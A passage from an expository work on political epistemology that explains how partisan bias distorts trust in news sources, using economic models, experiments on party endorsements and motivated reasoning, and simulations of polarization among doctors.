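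Expectation-based updating may use the hearer's opinions correctly and still do little to make her more accurate. Hahn and colleagues simulated hearers who received ten reports on one claim from one source. Those who adjusted their trust as the reports came in ended up about as accurate as those who kept it fixed at two thirds. The adjusting hearers had no independent evidence to check the source against. If they trusted it a little at first, its early reports shaped the beliefs by which they judged its later ones, so they could come to trust a source that consistently asserted a falsehood.

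A voter with opinions of her own on many subjects can better learn which sources to trust, provided those opinions are well calibrated, so that about seven in ten of the claims to which she gives a probability of 0.7 are true. If her opinions lean towards her party, she will come to trust every source more that leans the same way.

### When your own opinions lean

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model what happens to such a person over a lifetime of comparisons. In each period, people want to know some fact, called the state, but never learn its true value. The state might be how well masks stop a disease in one period and how much fraud there was in an election in the next. News sources report on it, and each person also reasons about it herself, either from first principles, such as whether droplets can pass through cloth, or from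 experience, such as which of her mask-wearing friends fell ill. Each question also has an ideological valence, which is the answer that best fits conservative ideology. The liberal answer is the opposite.

The model describes sources and people by correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. A source's accuracy is the correlation between its reports and the truth, and its bias is the correlation between its reports and the conservative answer. The accuracy and bias of a person's own reasoning are defined the same way. In the model, the conservative answer is near the truth no more often than the liberal one over many questions.

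Everybody in the model knows that her own reasoning is a weak guide. The crucial assumption is that she thinks it unbiased, so she expects its errors to follow no party. Gentzkow and colleagues cite psychological research in which people missed their own biases or underestimated them. Over time, a person observes how closely each source's reports match her own reasoning:

observed match = own accuracy × source's accuracy + own bias × source's bias

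Because she believes that her own bias is zero, she attributes the whole match to the source's accuracy. She divides it by her own accuracy to allow for the weakness of her reasoning, and gets

trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias ÷ own accuracy)

Suppose her reasoning has a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.1 with her party's line. It will then have a correlation of 0.1 with a perfect source, which has an accuracy of 1 and no bias, and also with a source that only repeats the party line, which has an accuracy of 0 and a bias of 1. In both cases she divides that correlation by 0.1 and concludes that the source is perfectly accurate. Her bias is tiny by ordinary standards, since the party line accounts for only 1% of the variation in her reasoning, but the truth also accounts for only 1%, so she can't tell the two sources apart.

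More experience doesn't help, because her trust settles on these values after an unlimited number of comparisons, and after a realistic number she may do worse. With 100 comparisons, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction, so even an unbiased person with such weak reasoning would need several hundred comparisons to tell a perfect source from a useless one.

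A smaller bias still distorts her ranking of sources. The table shows the model's results for three invented sources, as judged by a conservative voter whose reasoning has an accuracy of 0.1 and a bias of 0.05. A positive lean is conservative and a negative one is liberal.

| Source | True accuracy | True lean | Accuracy she infers | Lean she infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agency | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.35 |
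| Conservative newspaper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Liberal newspaper | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.72 |

She trusts the conservative newspaper more than the agency, although the agency is more accurate. A liberal with a bias of the same size would trust the liberal newspaper most.

The last column follows from what she comes to believe about politics. Her reasoning agrees with the conservative answer slightly more often than chance, and since she rules out bias, she concludes that conservative answers tend to be true. In this example she puts their correlation with the truth at 0.5, though it is really 0. An agency that doesn't lean towards those answers therefore seems liberal to her, while her own newspaper seems almost neutral. Both parties' supporters can thus sincerely accuse the same neutral agency of opposite biases. This may help explain divisions like the one Gentzkow and colleagues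 quote from a 2020 survey, in which 75% of conservative Republicans trusted news from Fox News and 77% of liberal Democrats distrusted it.

She may also come to overrate herself. In a version of the model where people are unsure how good their own reasoning is, they never end up underrating it, and biased people often end up overrating it. If her reasoning matches both a good source and her party's line more closely than it should, and she won't consider that she is biased, she can only conclude that she is a good judge. This resembles the bootstrapping that Elga calls absurd, because she has raised her opinion of herself without checking any of her answers.

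She can't avoid this distortion by ignoring her own opinions. Gentzkow and colleagues show that a person who initially trusts nothing could never rule out that a given source is perfectly accurate, that it is worthless, or that it is perfectly wrong. She has to start by trusting something. Instead of her own opinions, that could be her mother, the Bible, scientists or one newspaper, but the same distortion follows if it is biased and she is sure that it isn't.

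The distortion depends on the size of the voter's bias relative to her accuracy, so a better-informed person with the same bias judges sources much better. If the voter's reasoning had an accuracy of 0.5, she would rate the neutral agency at 0.6, the conservative newspaper at 0.55 and the liberal one at 0.45, which is the right order. A nurse's opinions are therefore a fairly good test of a newspaper's reporting on hospitals but a poor test of its reporting on tariffs.

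The model shows that small biases can produce large differences in trust, but it doesn't measure how biased or accurate anyone's reasoning is. It also assumes that the truth never comes out, which is too pessimistic even for politics. The formula is most worrying for questions, including many political ones, that a person knows little about and cares about for party reasons.

### Whether a varied diet of news helps

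People in the model weight each source by how well it fits their own reasoning. Reading the other side's news, as partisans are usually advised to do, can therefore reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or increase it.

Suppose the voter whose reasoning has a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.1 with the party line now hears both the perfect source and the line-repeater every day. They often contradict each other, so she knows they can't both be perfect. If she is unsure how good her own reasoning is, she can explain what she sees by raising her own accuracy from 0.1 to 0.14 and rating each source 0.71. She then counts them equally and becomes certain of an answer midway between the truth and the party line. If she had heard only the perfect source, the party line would hardly have affected her.

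Whether a variety of sources helps depends on how biased people already are. Gentzkow and colleagues analyse a market with a neutral source and one partisan source on each side. Suppose the neutral source is perfect, and each partisan source has an accuracy of 0.6 and a lean of 0.8. Disagreement between typical conservatives and liberals is measured from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum).

| People's bias compared with their accuracy | Disagreement if each follows the one source they trust most | Disagreement if everyone follows all three |
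|---|---|---|
| 30% as large | 0 | 0.08 |
| 75% as large | 0.59 | 0.36 |

If they had to choose one source, mildly biased people would all choose the neutral one, so adding partisan sources only lets them build a mixture closer to their own prejudices. Strongly biased people would choose their own side's source, so adding the others moves them a little closer to the truth.

Having more outlets can also make things worse. In the model, a monopolist reports accurately and without bias, because by leaning it would lose as much trust in one camp as it gained in the other. When many outlets compete, some adopt whatever lean wins the most trust from each camp. The economists assume that outlets earn more when their audience trusts them more, and that they know what their audience believes. A real monopolist might have an owner with political aims, so this is a weak argument for having fewer newspapers.

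Worsnip argues that people have an obligation not to get their news only from outlets that share their politics, even if their politics are correct. His main reason is that outlets leave things out, as when a talk show host never mentions the evidence on climate change.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different faults. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, every source reports on every question, so nobody misses a story. Worsnip's listener needs to learn that certain facts exist, and she can do that without much trust in the outlet that mentions them. If a liberal paper reports that a conservative governor's tax cut has left the state short of money for schools, a conservative who rates the paper at 0.25 now has a question that her own side's paper might never have raised, and she can look up the answer in the state's accounts.

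Diversifying therefore works best when the reader can check a story against something both sides accept, such as a budget, a court ruling or a vote, and worst when she has only her own hunches to judge by. A parent who knows little immunology gains nothing by adding an anti-vaccine channel to her doctor's advice for the sake of balance, because she can't tell that the channel is the one misreporting the research. Worsnip's argument is about the political leanings of news outlets, and it doesn't require people to treat every fringe source as one side of a debate.

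### What people do when they learn the answer

The model's bleak results depend on the truth staying hidden. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) describes three experiments that revealed it. Participants repeatedly received messages from a member of their own party or the other, followed by feedback that let them learn which source was reliable. At first they gave more weight to their own side, especially if they strongly disliked the other party. Over the rounds, this favouritism shrank and sometimes reversed, as supporters of both parties gave more weight to whichever source had proved reliable. They learned equally well whether the messages were political or neutral, and whether or not they were paid for accuracy.

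Lois, Tsakas and Riedl (2023), in *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions*, found the same pattern in two experiments with Democrats and Republicans. In each round, participants estimated some quantity, received information from a partisan source and revised their estimate. How quickly they learned depended on the strength of the evidence about a source's reliability, but not on the source's party or the political relevance of the topic. *Facts Over Partisanship* similarly found that people learned less when it was harder to tell how reliable a source was. This matters outside the laboratory, where evidence about reliability is usually much weaker than in an experiment that corrects people after every answer.

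Other experiments support the main finding. In *Sincere or motivated partisan bias in advice-taking*, participants who got feedback suggesting that opposing partisans were competent at a task moved substantially in their favour. *Mechanisms of mistrust* compared full feedback with noisy feedback. Participants generally learned to follow trustworthy sources, ignore useless ones and reverse the reports of sources that were reliably wrong, and they did better with full feedback. They also detected biased news sources, though less completely.

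The same thing can happen with loyalties other than party. *Ethnic discrimination unlearned* studied a repeated trust game, in which participants invest money with partners and see how each one treats them. It found that an initial bias based on partners' ethnicity disappeared with experience, whereas earlier studies of such games had found that it shrank but did not vanish. Participants learned at the same rate from partners of every ethnicity, so they didn't use that bias to explain away what they saw.

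The preprint *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* is less encouraging. In two preregistered experiments, 735 people judged the accuracy of political headlines from a reliable source and an unreliable one, saw a fact-check after each judgment, and then judged the headline again. Their beliefs about the headlines changed almost as much as Bayes' theorem recommends, though they followed it less closely when the content was politically charged. Their trust in the sources responded less to the fact-checks, and least when the sources carried party labels, when the fact-check was unwelcome to the participant's side, or when participants decided whether to share the headline instead of whether it was accurate.

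Some of this slowness is reasonable. A fact-check may settle whether one headline is true, but it is only one item in the source's record. If a newspaper has been right 90 times out of 100 and then makes a mistake, its score falls only from 90% to 89%. That doesn't explain why party labels slowed people down, since a labelled source's mistakes count as much as an unlabelled one's. A reader who thinks the fact-checker is biased could also reasonably discount an unwelcome fact-check, but that should have slowed her change of belief about the headline too.

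This preprint and *Facts Over Partisanship* reach different conclusions about whether party labels interfere with learning, though both found that people don't simply refuse to learn. Their tasks differed. Participants in one weighed numerical or factual messages from partisans, while those in the other judged news headlines, which may come closer to ordinary politics. The larger practical difference is between experiments and voters' lives. In the experiments somebody trustworthy announces the answer every time, whereas in politics partisans dispute both the answer and who is entitled to announce it.

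### Finding political claims that get settled

The voter can learn more about a commentator from a few settled claims than from a great many comparisons with her own weak opinions. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be right on 90% of checkable claims or on 60%. If she checks ten and finds nine correct, she should be about 91% confident that he is the more accurate kind. Someone relying on reasoning with an accuracy of 0.1 would need hundreds of comparisons to learn as much.

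Commentators make some claims that anyone can check later, usually against a record that both parties accept. They predict election results, court rulings, inflation and unemployment, and they describe what a bill says or what an opponent said in a speech.

The voter has to choose which claims to check before she knows how they turned out. Gentzkow and colleagues cite evidence that people more easily remember what suits their views, so if she tries to recall each commentator's blunders, she will probably think of more from the other side. She would get a fairer sample by writing down ten predictions from each commentator on the day they are made. She should also give little credit for easy predictions, such as that a safe Republican seat will stay Republican, because everybody gets those right.

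A source's accuracy on one subject is only partial evidence of its accuracy on another. A newspaper may print accurate unemployment figures because anyone can check them, but be careless about crimes by immigrants because few readers will check. If the voter tests the paper only on matters the parties don't dispute, she learns how competent its reporters are but not how much they slant the news for their side. A better test includes claims that were awkward for the paper's party when the paper made them, or that the paper would have liked to be false.

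Many of the claims that matter most to her will never be settled in this way. She can't test directly whether a commentator is right about how a higher minimum wage affects jobs in the long run. But she may be able to learn which economists have forecast employment well and which commentators report those economists' findings accurately, since she can check both.

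## Judging whether people's trust in their own side is reasonable

The voter can find out whether she has overrated a commentator by keeping a record of his predictions. Researchers have tried to learn whether partisans in general overrate their own side, and what motivates their trust. An experiment that answers one of these questions doesn't settle the other. Someone who wants only the truth may still give her party more credit than it has earned, and someone who repeats the party line out of loyalty may happen to give it about the right weight.

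### Loyal partisans and trusting partisans

Suppose Carla and Dana are Republicans who had no opinion about a proposed tariff until they heard that their party's leaders supported it. Now both support it, Carla because she wants to stay in good standing with her friends and Dana because she thinks the leaders know more about trade than she does. A pollster would record the same answer from both. Van Doorn calls this the observational equivalence problem and notes that many researchers think it has stalled the debate about partisan motives.

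Questioning people about their beliefs may not reveal whether a motive besides accuracy shaped them. The political scientist Andrew Little, in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, shows that in a natural model of belief, every person with such a motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone without the motive who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the evidence Carla has seen supports a credence of 0.5 in a claim that flatters her party, but her wish to agree triples the odds, so she reports 0.75. Dana has no such wish, but her earlier experience had already brought her to 0.75. Then both hear a report against the claim with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Carla's evidence now supports odds of 1/2, which she triples to 1.5. Dana halves her odds from 3 to 1.5. Both are now at 0.6, and their credences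 will stay equal however many reports they both hear.

Little concludes that researchers can't detect motivated reasoning by comparing how Republicans and Democrats respond to the same information. Showing that an unbiased person could have responded the same way doesn't rule out motivated reasoning either.

Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to accept that human activity is a primary cause of climate change, although the evidence for it is overwhelming. A popular explanation is that they reject information that contradicts their side. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that much of the research behind this explanation fits equally well with people wanting to be accurate but disagreeing about which sources are credible.

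### What a test has to do

Researchers who want to learn why people believe their own side have to vary people's motives while holding their information constant. Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* reports that scholars now mostly agree on this but argues that nobody has yet done it cleanly. Judging whether people trust their side too much requires an independent measure of each side's accuracy.

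The best-known experiments, which change the party label on a message and record how opinions shift, do neither of these things. A new label changes both what Carla wants to believe and what Dana has reason to believe, so a large effect is unsurprising on either account.

### Experiments that change the label

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2011) asked people whether particular scientists, all equally qualified, were experts whose opinions the average person should consider on climate change, nuclear waste or gun control. Van Doorn reports that participants tended to accept a scientist as an expert if he supported the prevailing view in their own cultural group, and tended not to if he opposed it.

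Kahan's team saw people selecting evidence to suit their group. An honest reasoner would do something similar, though, because it is reasonable to trust a stranger less when he says something you think improbable. Suppose two people are each 80% confident that a well-qualified scientist is always right, and think that otherwise he guesses. The scientist then says that humans are warming the planet. Someone who was already 90% confident of this should become 88% confident that he is always right, while someone who was only 10% confident of it should fall to 44%. They now disagree about his expertise, though both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly.

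That defends only part of what Kahan's participants did. Participants were asked about considering a scientist's opinion, and a 44% chance that he is always right is an excellent reason to consider it. Also, a man who stops counting scientists as experts when they disagree with him will be left only with experts who agree, and he may mistake their agreement for evidence that science is on his side.

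People don't seem to fall into this trap completely. Kahan's theory predicts that telling the public about a scientific consensus will drive the two sides further apart. Van der Linden says in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017), his reply to Kahan's criticism of his research, that this prediction has largely failed. Cook and Lewandowsky did see American conservatives move away from the consensus, but only a few.

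James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013) tested whether a party's endorsement can outweigh a good argument. As Millar describes the experiment, participants read a strong argument on one side of a policy question and a clearly weak one on the other. Participants who saw no mention of parties moved towards the strong argument. Those who were told that members of Congress from their own party endorsed the side with the weak argument, and that members from the other party opposed it, moved significantly towards the weak argument.

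Trust in her party can lead a voter to oppose a policy even when she recognizes that the argument for it is stronger, damning as that looks. Suppose she gives the strong argument for the policy a likelihood ratio of 3 and the weak argument against it a ratio of 1.5. Together they raise her confidence that the policy is good from 0.5 to 0.67. If she also gives her party's opposition a ratio of 4 against the policy, her confidence falls to 0.33. She thinks the politicians probably know something that the better argument leaves out.

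Whether 4 is reasonable depends on whether the politicians would have opposed the policy whatever its merits, and the experiment did not measure that.

Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) found that telling Republicans that Donald Trump supported a stereotypically liberal policy made them 15% more likely to endorse it. Loyalty could explain this, which would mean that many voters will set aside their principles when their leader does. But an endorsement that goes against the speaker's usual position is also strong evidence, so these Republicans may have concluded that the case for the policy was better than they had thought.

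Van Doorn favours this second reading. He cites a study of immigration beliefs by Afrouzi and colleagues, in which the speaker's identity made a message more persuasive only when a party leader spoke against the party line to the party's own members. He also cites later work by Barber and Pope suggesting that party endorsements rarely move people on issues they consider important. But loyalty could also explain the finding by Afrouzi and colleagues. If the leader decides what a good Republican thinks, a loyal follower has reason to change her view when the leader's position changes, but not when the leader repeats the usual line.

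Evidence about how people process endorsements is just as open to two interpretations. According to Millar, the more people trusted their party's advice on energy policy, the more its endorsement influenced them. Some experiments have also found that people take longer to decide when they know the parties' positions, and that endorsements often have more influence on people who know more about the subject. These findings are evidence against the idea that voters follow their party mainly to save effort. But they don't show whether voters spend the extra time weighing the endorsement or looking for reasons to agree with it.

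### Experiments that hold the information fixed

Paying people for correct answers can change their motives without telling them anything new. Van Doorn reports a 2015 study by John Bullock and colleagues in which small payments cut the gap between Republicans and Democrats on factual questions by at least 60%. In another study, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to say that an unlabelled photograph of Trump's inauguration showed a bigger crowd than one of Obama's, though it obviously didn't. Many of these people were probably cheering for their side without believing what they said, like a football fan who says his team is the best in the world.

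Surveys exaggerate how far partisans' beliefs differ. This makes partisans look more accurate but less candid, and we learn little from it about the gap that remains when participants are paid for correct answers. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers would pay for, in which case the 60% figure overstates how much of the gap was insincere.

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, told some participants a fact that bore on a political opinion and asked for their opinion. They asked others what their opinion would be if the fact were true. People have little reason to resist a hypothetical. According to Little's later work with Salvatore Nunnari, people's opinions changed less in response to the real fact, particularly when it was unfavourable to their views. That suggests they were motivated to resist it. But they may simply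 have doubted that the researchers' "fact" was true, which they could not do with a hypothetical.

The most careful of these tests relies on the order in which people learn things. Someone who follows Bayes' theorem reaches the same conclusion whichever of two reports she hears first, because multiplying her odds by 4 and then by 1/2 gives the same result as multiplying in the reverse order. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, reasoned that loyalty could make the order matter. A voter who already knows that her party supports a measure may dismiss an argument against it, but if she reads the argument first, she has no reason yet to resist it. If so, her party's endorsement should have more effect when it comes first.

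The researchers recruited 1,500 Americans who identified with one of the two parties and showed them six real state ballot measures, such as Colorado's 2024 proposal for ranked choice voting. Each measure had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show one participant two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, and another participant the reverse. Everyone also read a short argument for or against the measure, either before or after seeing the politicians' positions.

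An endorsement from the participant's own party raised support by about 12 points out of 100 compared with one from the other party. A favourable argument raised it by about 5.5 points compared with an unfavourable one. The order in which participants saw them made no difference. The estimated effect of seeing the endorsement first was slightly negative, and the data rule out a positive effect of more than about one point. Participants who saw the endorsement first were also no better at remembering arguments that suited their party.

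In a second experiment, another 1,500 people read about three of these measures and wrote an argument for or against each one, with the side assigned at random. Those assigned to argue in favour ended up about 7 points more supportive than those assigned to argue against if they learned their side after reading, and about 12 points if they learned it before. The experiment did not involve parties. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that people slant information when they have a case to make, and that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to it than ordinary voters.

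Little and Nunnari's test can't show whether people give a party's endorsement too much weight. If Carla gives the same loyalty bonus to any measure her leaders support, she will give it whether she hears about their support first or last, so the bonus could account for the whole 12 points without producing any order effect. Little and Nunnari do have good evidence that endorsements don't distort how people read *other* evidence, at least on measures that neither party owns.

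Their finding differs from that of Thaler, who found that people judged sources partly by whether a message suited their politics. Thaler used topics that partisans care about, including gun laws, racial discrimination and immigration. Ranked choice voting in Colorado arouses weaker feelings, which may be why loyalty had no detectable effect there.

Intelligence doesn't appear to make partisans more biased, though some psychologists have feared it would. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's beliefs after they received political information with those of an unbiased reasoner. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, ended up closer to the unbiased reasoner's beliefs. If people used their reasoning ability mainly to defend their party, the best reasoners should have ended up further away.

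### Preferring allies where politics is irrelevant

Joseph Marks and colleagues (2019) asked people to recognise and sort unfamiliar shapes, a task in which politics should not matter, and found that they preferred to defer to others who shared their political views. Woodard finds this disturbing because it is like thinking a mechanic is worse at his job for voting differently from us.

Van Doorn replies that the participants may have expected their allies to be more sincere, not better at sorting shapes. Some people don't take psychology experiments seriously, especially when the task is trivial. A participant might reasonably guess that someone who shares her values is less likely to give her a joke answer or mislead her on purpose.

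The reply can justify only a small preference for one's own side. An opponent who sorts the shapes correctly 80% of the time when he is trying, but answers at random on one trial in ten, will still be right 77% of the time. He would have to answer at random on more than a third of the trials before a serious ally who is right 70% of the time became the better adviser. Once a participant has seen how often each adviser is right, the advisers' politics can add almost no information, because that record already includes the effect of any jokes and lies.

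Marks and colleagues let participants learn how accurate each adviser was at the task, but participants still preferred like-minded advisers and were more influenced by them. This is one of the few cases where the error is fairly clear, whatever its cause. Feedback doesn't always eliminate favouritism, although it did reduce it in *Facts Over Partisanship*.

### How accurate people think each party is

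Most of these experiments infer trust from changes of opinion. In *Fact Polarization*, Valeria Burdea, William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon asked about it directly. They first had 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans judge whether political and economic statements were true. One false statement was that fewer than half of state prisoners in the United States were serving time for violent crimes. They kept only the statements on which the two groups had been equally accurate, then asked other people how many of the 100 Democrats and how many of the 100 Republicans had judged each one correctly.

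People thought that members of their own party were about 9 points more accurate than members of the other. The true difference was zero, so they were mistaken, whether out of loyalty or in good faith. An individual might still have had a fair reason to expect some difference, because they did not know that the researchers had chosen the statements for equal accuracy. But people on both sides favoured their own party, and the two parties can't each be more accurate than the other.

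A nine-point error in comparing the two sides' reliability matters little for a single report but a lot when many reports agree. Suppose a partisan thinks that her own side is right 65% of the time and the other side 56%, when both are right 60% of the time. She will multiply her odds that a claim is true by 1.9 if one ally reports it and by 1.3 if one opponent does, when she should multiply them by 1.5 in both cases. If ten independent allies agree, she will multiply her odds by about 490, and if ten independent opponents agree, by only about 11, when the right figure for both is about 58. Partisans also tend to think that members of their own side are more independent of one another than their opponents are, which widens the gap further.

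Burdea and colleagues compared several explanations for why people underrate their opponents. If people knew too little about their opponents, those who knew more should have made smaller errors, but the researchers found little consistent support for this. They also found little consistent support for the idea that attachment to one's own group causes the bias. The best predictor of the bias was coldness towards the other party. Democrats showed more bias than Republicans, although the mechanisms seemed to be the same for both.

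Disliking people is no evidence that they are wrong about prison statistics, so this seems to count against the claim that partisans are just estimating reliability as well as they can. People might instead dislike the other party's supporters because they think those supporters believe nonsense. Even then, the estimate would be wrong, and dislike is likely to make people slower to correct it.

### Whether people look past the source

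Some studies have found that the source matters less than the gap in trust would suggest. In *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 268 and 260 participants, on 1 November 2024, four days before the American presidential election. They asked each person how likely Trump was to win, showed them an expert's opinion, and asked again, paying more for estimates that turned out closer to the result.

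In the first experiment, the expert was the polling analyst Nate Silver, who had said his gut told him Trump would win. In the second, it was the historian Allan Lichtman, who had predicted that Kamala Harris would win. Some participants read that the opinion came from the *New York Times* and others that it came from Fox News. The table converts the average changes into likelihood ratios in favour of the candidate the expert named, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms.

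| Participants and outlet | Silver expects Trump to win | Lichtman expects Harris to win |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, *New York Times* | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| Democrats, Fox News | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| Republicans, *New York Times* | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Republicans, Fox News | 1.12 | 1.10 |

Republicans gave the most weight to the pro-Trump opinion when it came from the *New York Times*, and Democrats gave the most weight to the pro-Harris opinion when it came from Fox News. Bronnikov and colleagues conclude that surprise changed people's beliefs more than the source did.

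Their data support this only weakly. The differences between the two outlets were too small to distinguish from chance, and the researchers inferred how surprised people were instead of measuring it. Contrary to the theory, Republicans in the second experiment changed their estimates least when they read on Fox News that Harris would win, which should have surprised them. Participants did change their estimates more when their first one was further from the expert's opinion, which fits the theory. But people who carelessly give an extreme number the first time tend to give a more moderate one the second time, and that would produce the same pattern.

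The test was also easy for partisans to pass. Both outlets were only repeating what a well-known person had said, and neither had much reason to invent it. A Democrat who thinks Fox News slants its reporting can still believe that it quoted Lichtman correctly.

*Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media* reports a harder test, in which people read an article excerpt containing true or false information and attributed to CNN, Fox News or no outlet. Neither Democrats nor Republicans judged the excerpt blindly by its source. Van Doorn cites similar findings about headlines. People seldom believed implausible headlines even from their own side, and readily believed plausible ones from outlets they distrusted.

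Strong evidence can also overcome loyalty outside the laboratory. A damaging video about Partygate, the scandal over gatherings that British officials held during COVID-19 lockdowns, came out while a nationally representative survey was under way. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) compared answers from before and after the release and found that even the governing party's supporters rated the government lower afterwards. Onishi attributes this to clear evidence of severe misconduct and clear responsibility for it, and few political disputes offer both.

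### Holding firm when half the country disagrees

People seem less responsive to the mere fact that others disagree. In *Mechanisms of Belief Persistence in the Face of Societal Disagreement*, Oktar and Lombrozo gave each participant one of 16 controversial statements about science, religion, morality or politics, such as that human activity is a major contributor to climate change or that American gun laws are not strict enough. Participants said whether they agreed and estimated how many Americans shared their view, which on average was a little under half. When asked whether this disagreement made them question their view, 86% of 356 people in the first experiment and 87% of 354 in the second said it did not.

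The first experiment also asked people to explain themselves. Of the answers the researchers could classify, 57% cited evidence or competence, typically saying that those who disagreed had less evidence or were less competent. Only 6% mentioned personal or social costs of changing one's mind. In the second experiment, people rated ready-made explanations from 1 to 7. Social and personal costs again came last, averaging 2.8, compared with 3.8 for evidence and competence.

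So people who hold firm mostly think of themselves as Dana, not Carla. But few of us would tell a researcher, or admit to ourselves, that we believe something to keep our friends, and Oktar and Lombrozo acknowledge that people might have made up their explanations afterwards. One participant wrote that people who disagreed were "unintelligent" and had no evidence at all. That reason is about competence, but it relies on the participant's own side of the dispute, and Christensen would not accept this kind of reason.

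The 86% of people who held firm were not necessarily being dogmatic. They had themselves supplied the figure for how divided the country was, so the question told them nothing new, and anyone who had already allowed for the disagreement had no reason to do so again. Holding firm was also right for some statements, such as that vaccines do not cause autism. No number of unqualified people who disagree should make anyone less confident of that. The result is more troubling for the political statements, many of which depend on hard questions of fact or value. The experiment can't show how many of the people who held firm on those had ever taken the disagreement into account.

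### Where the favouritism is mistaken

The evidence of error is strongest in studies where researchers could check people's judgments against a correct answer. Partisans overrate ordinary members of their own party on matters of fact, and some prefer allies' advice on tasks that have nothing to do with politics. The voter probably shares these habits. If she thinks Republicans are several points better than Democrats at telling true statements from false ones, she should assume that most of that difference comes from her own bias unless she has checked it. She should also judge whether a scientist is an expert by his training and record, even when she has some reason to doubt what he says.

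The experiments don't show how much weight a voter should give to her party leaders' support for a policy, which is probably the form of partisan trust that matters most in elections. Druckman, Barber and Pope, and Little and Nunnari all measured how much endorsements changed people's views, but not how much those views should have changed, because nobody knew which policy was right for each participant.

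Researchers could get closer to an answer by having some voters study a measure thoroughly, with arguments and evidence from both sides, before learning where the parties stand. If those voters usually agreed with their own party's leaders, an endorsement would be a good guide for voters without time to study the measure, and a shift of 12 points might even be too small. If they agreed only about half the time, almost any shift would be too large.

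## What happens to a group when everyone trusts their own side more

A voter who trusts her party's leaders too much may make a mistake about one ballot measure. When millions of people do the same, their mistakes spread, because each person is also a source of evidence for others. Researchers can't run an experiment on a whole society for decades, so they simulate one on a computer, with agents (simulated people) who gather evidence, talk to one another and change their minds by fixed rules. Simulations can show what is enough to cause an outcome, though not how common it is in real politics. They show that it takes very little to cause polarization, in which groups hold stable opposed beliefs even though they can exchange information.

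### People who discount those who disagree

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) use the example of Lyme disease, an infection that people catch from ticks. Doctors have argued for decades about whether it can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Most think it can't, and randomised trials found no benefit from long courses, but a minority prescribe them anyway. Each camp distrusts the other's evidence, although both seem to want their patients to recover.

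In the model, a group of doctors chooses between an old treatment and a new one. Everyone knows that the old one works half the time. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and in fact it is better. The simulation then runs as follows:

1. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new treatment is better.
2. In each round, doctors with a credence of at least 0.5 give the new treatment to a fixed number of patients. The others use the old one and so learn nothing.
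3. All the doctors report their results honestly to all the others.
4. Each doctor updates on her own results by Bayes' theorem, and gives less weight to a colleague's results the further the colleague's credence is from hers.

Without the discount in the fourth step, the doctors always end up agreeing, usually on the better treatment. The discount depends on how sure a doctor is that her colleague's results are genuine:

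trust in the results = 1 − min(1, *m* × *d*) × (1 − *p*)

Here *d* is the distance between the two doctors' credences, *m* is how quickly mistrust grows with distance, and *p* is the probability she gave to such results before she heard of them. She works out what her credence would be if the results were genuine and if they weren't, then averages the two, weighted by her trust. When *m* × *d* reaches 1, her trust equals *p*, so the report leaves her credence unchanged. If *m* is 2, she ignores anyone whose credence is at least 0.5 away from hers.

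In one of O'Connor and Weatherall's examples, a doctor with a credence of 0.6 tries the new treatment on ten patients, and seven recover. A sceptical colleague has a credence of 0.3. The table adds a second round, in which seven of ten patients again recover, and a second sceptic who starts at 0.2.

| Doctor | At the start | After the first result | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one testing the treatment | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
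| First sceptic | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Second sceptic | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Second sceptic, if she trusted the results fully | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The first sceptic becomes just confident enough to try the treatment herself. The second sceptic's credence rises a little, but the tester's rises much more, and the gap between them is now 0.61. The sceptic stops listening to the tester, and since she uses only the old treatment, she never gets any evidence of her own. Both sceptics heard the same honest reports, but they responded differently because their starting credences differed by 0.1.

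O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, varying the number of doctors from 2 to 20, the patients per round from 1 to 100, the new treatment's success rate from 50.1% to 80%, and *m* from 0 to 3. Overall, 40% of the simulations ended in agreement on the better treatment, 10% in agreement on the worse one and 50% in polarization. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings chosen and because a single permanent holdout counted as polarization. The trends are more informative. As *m* rose, more simulations ended in polarization, and more doctors in those simulations held the false belief. When *m* was 1, permanent polarization couldn't occur, but agreement took two or three times as long as without mistrust.

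In a second version, doctors treat a distant colleague's results as evidence for the opposite conclusion. The sceptics then become almost certain of the falsehood instead of staying doubtful, and usually more doctors end up wrong.

### How unrelated opinions come to travel together

The doctors disagree about one question, whereas Republicans and Democrats disagree about many. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) gave their agents two unrelated questions and made each agent's mistrust of another depend on the distance between their credences on both. This distance is the length of the straight line between the two agents on a graph with one question on each axis. Credences run from 0 to 1, so the distance can be as large as 1.41.

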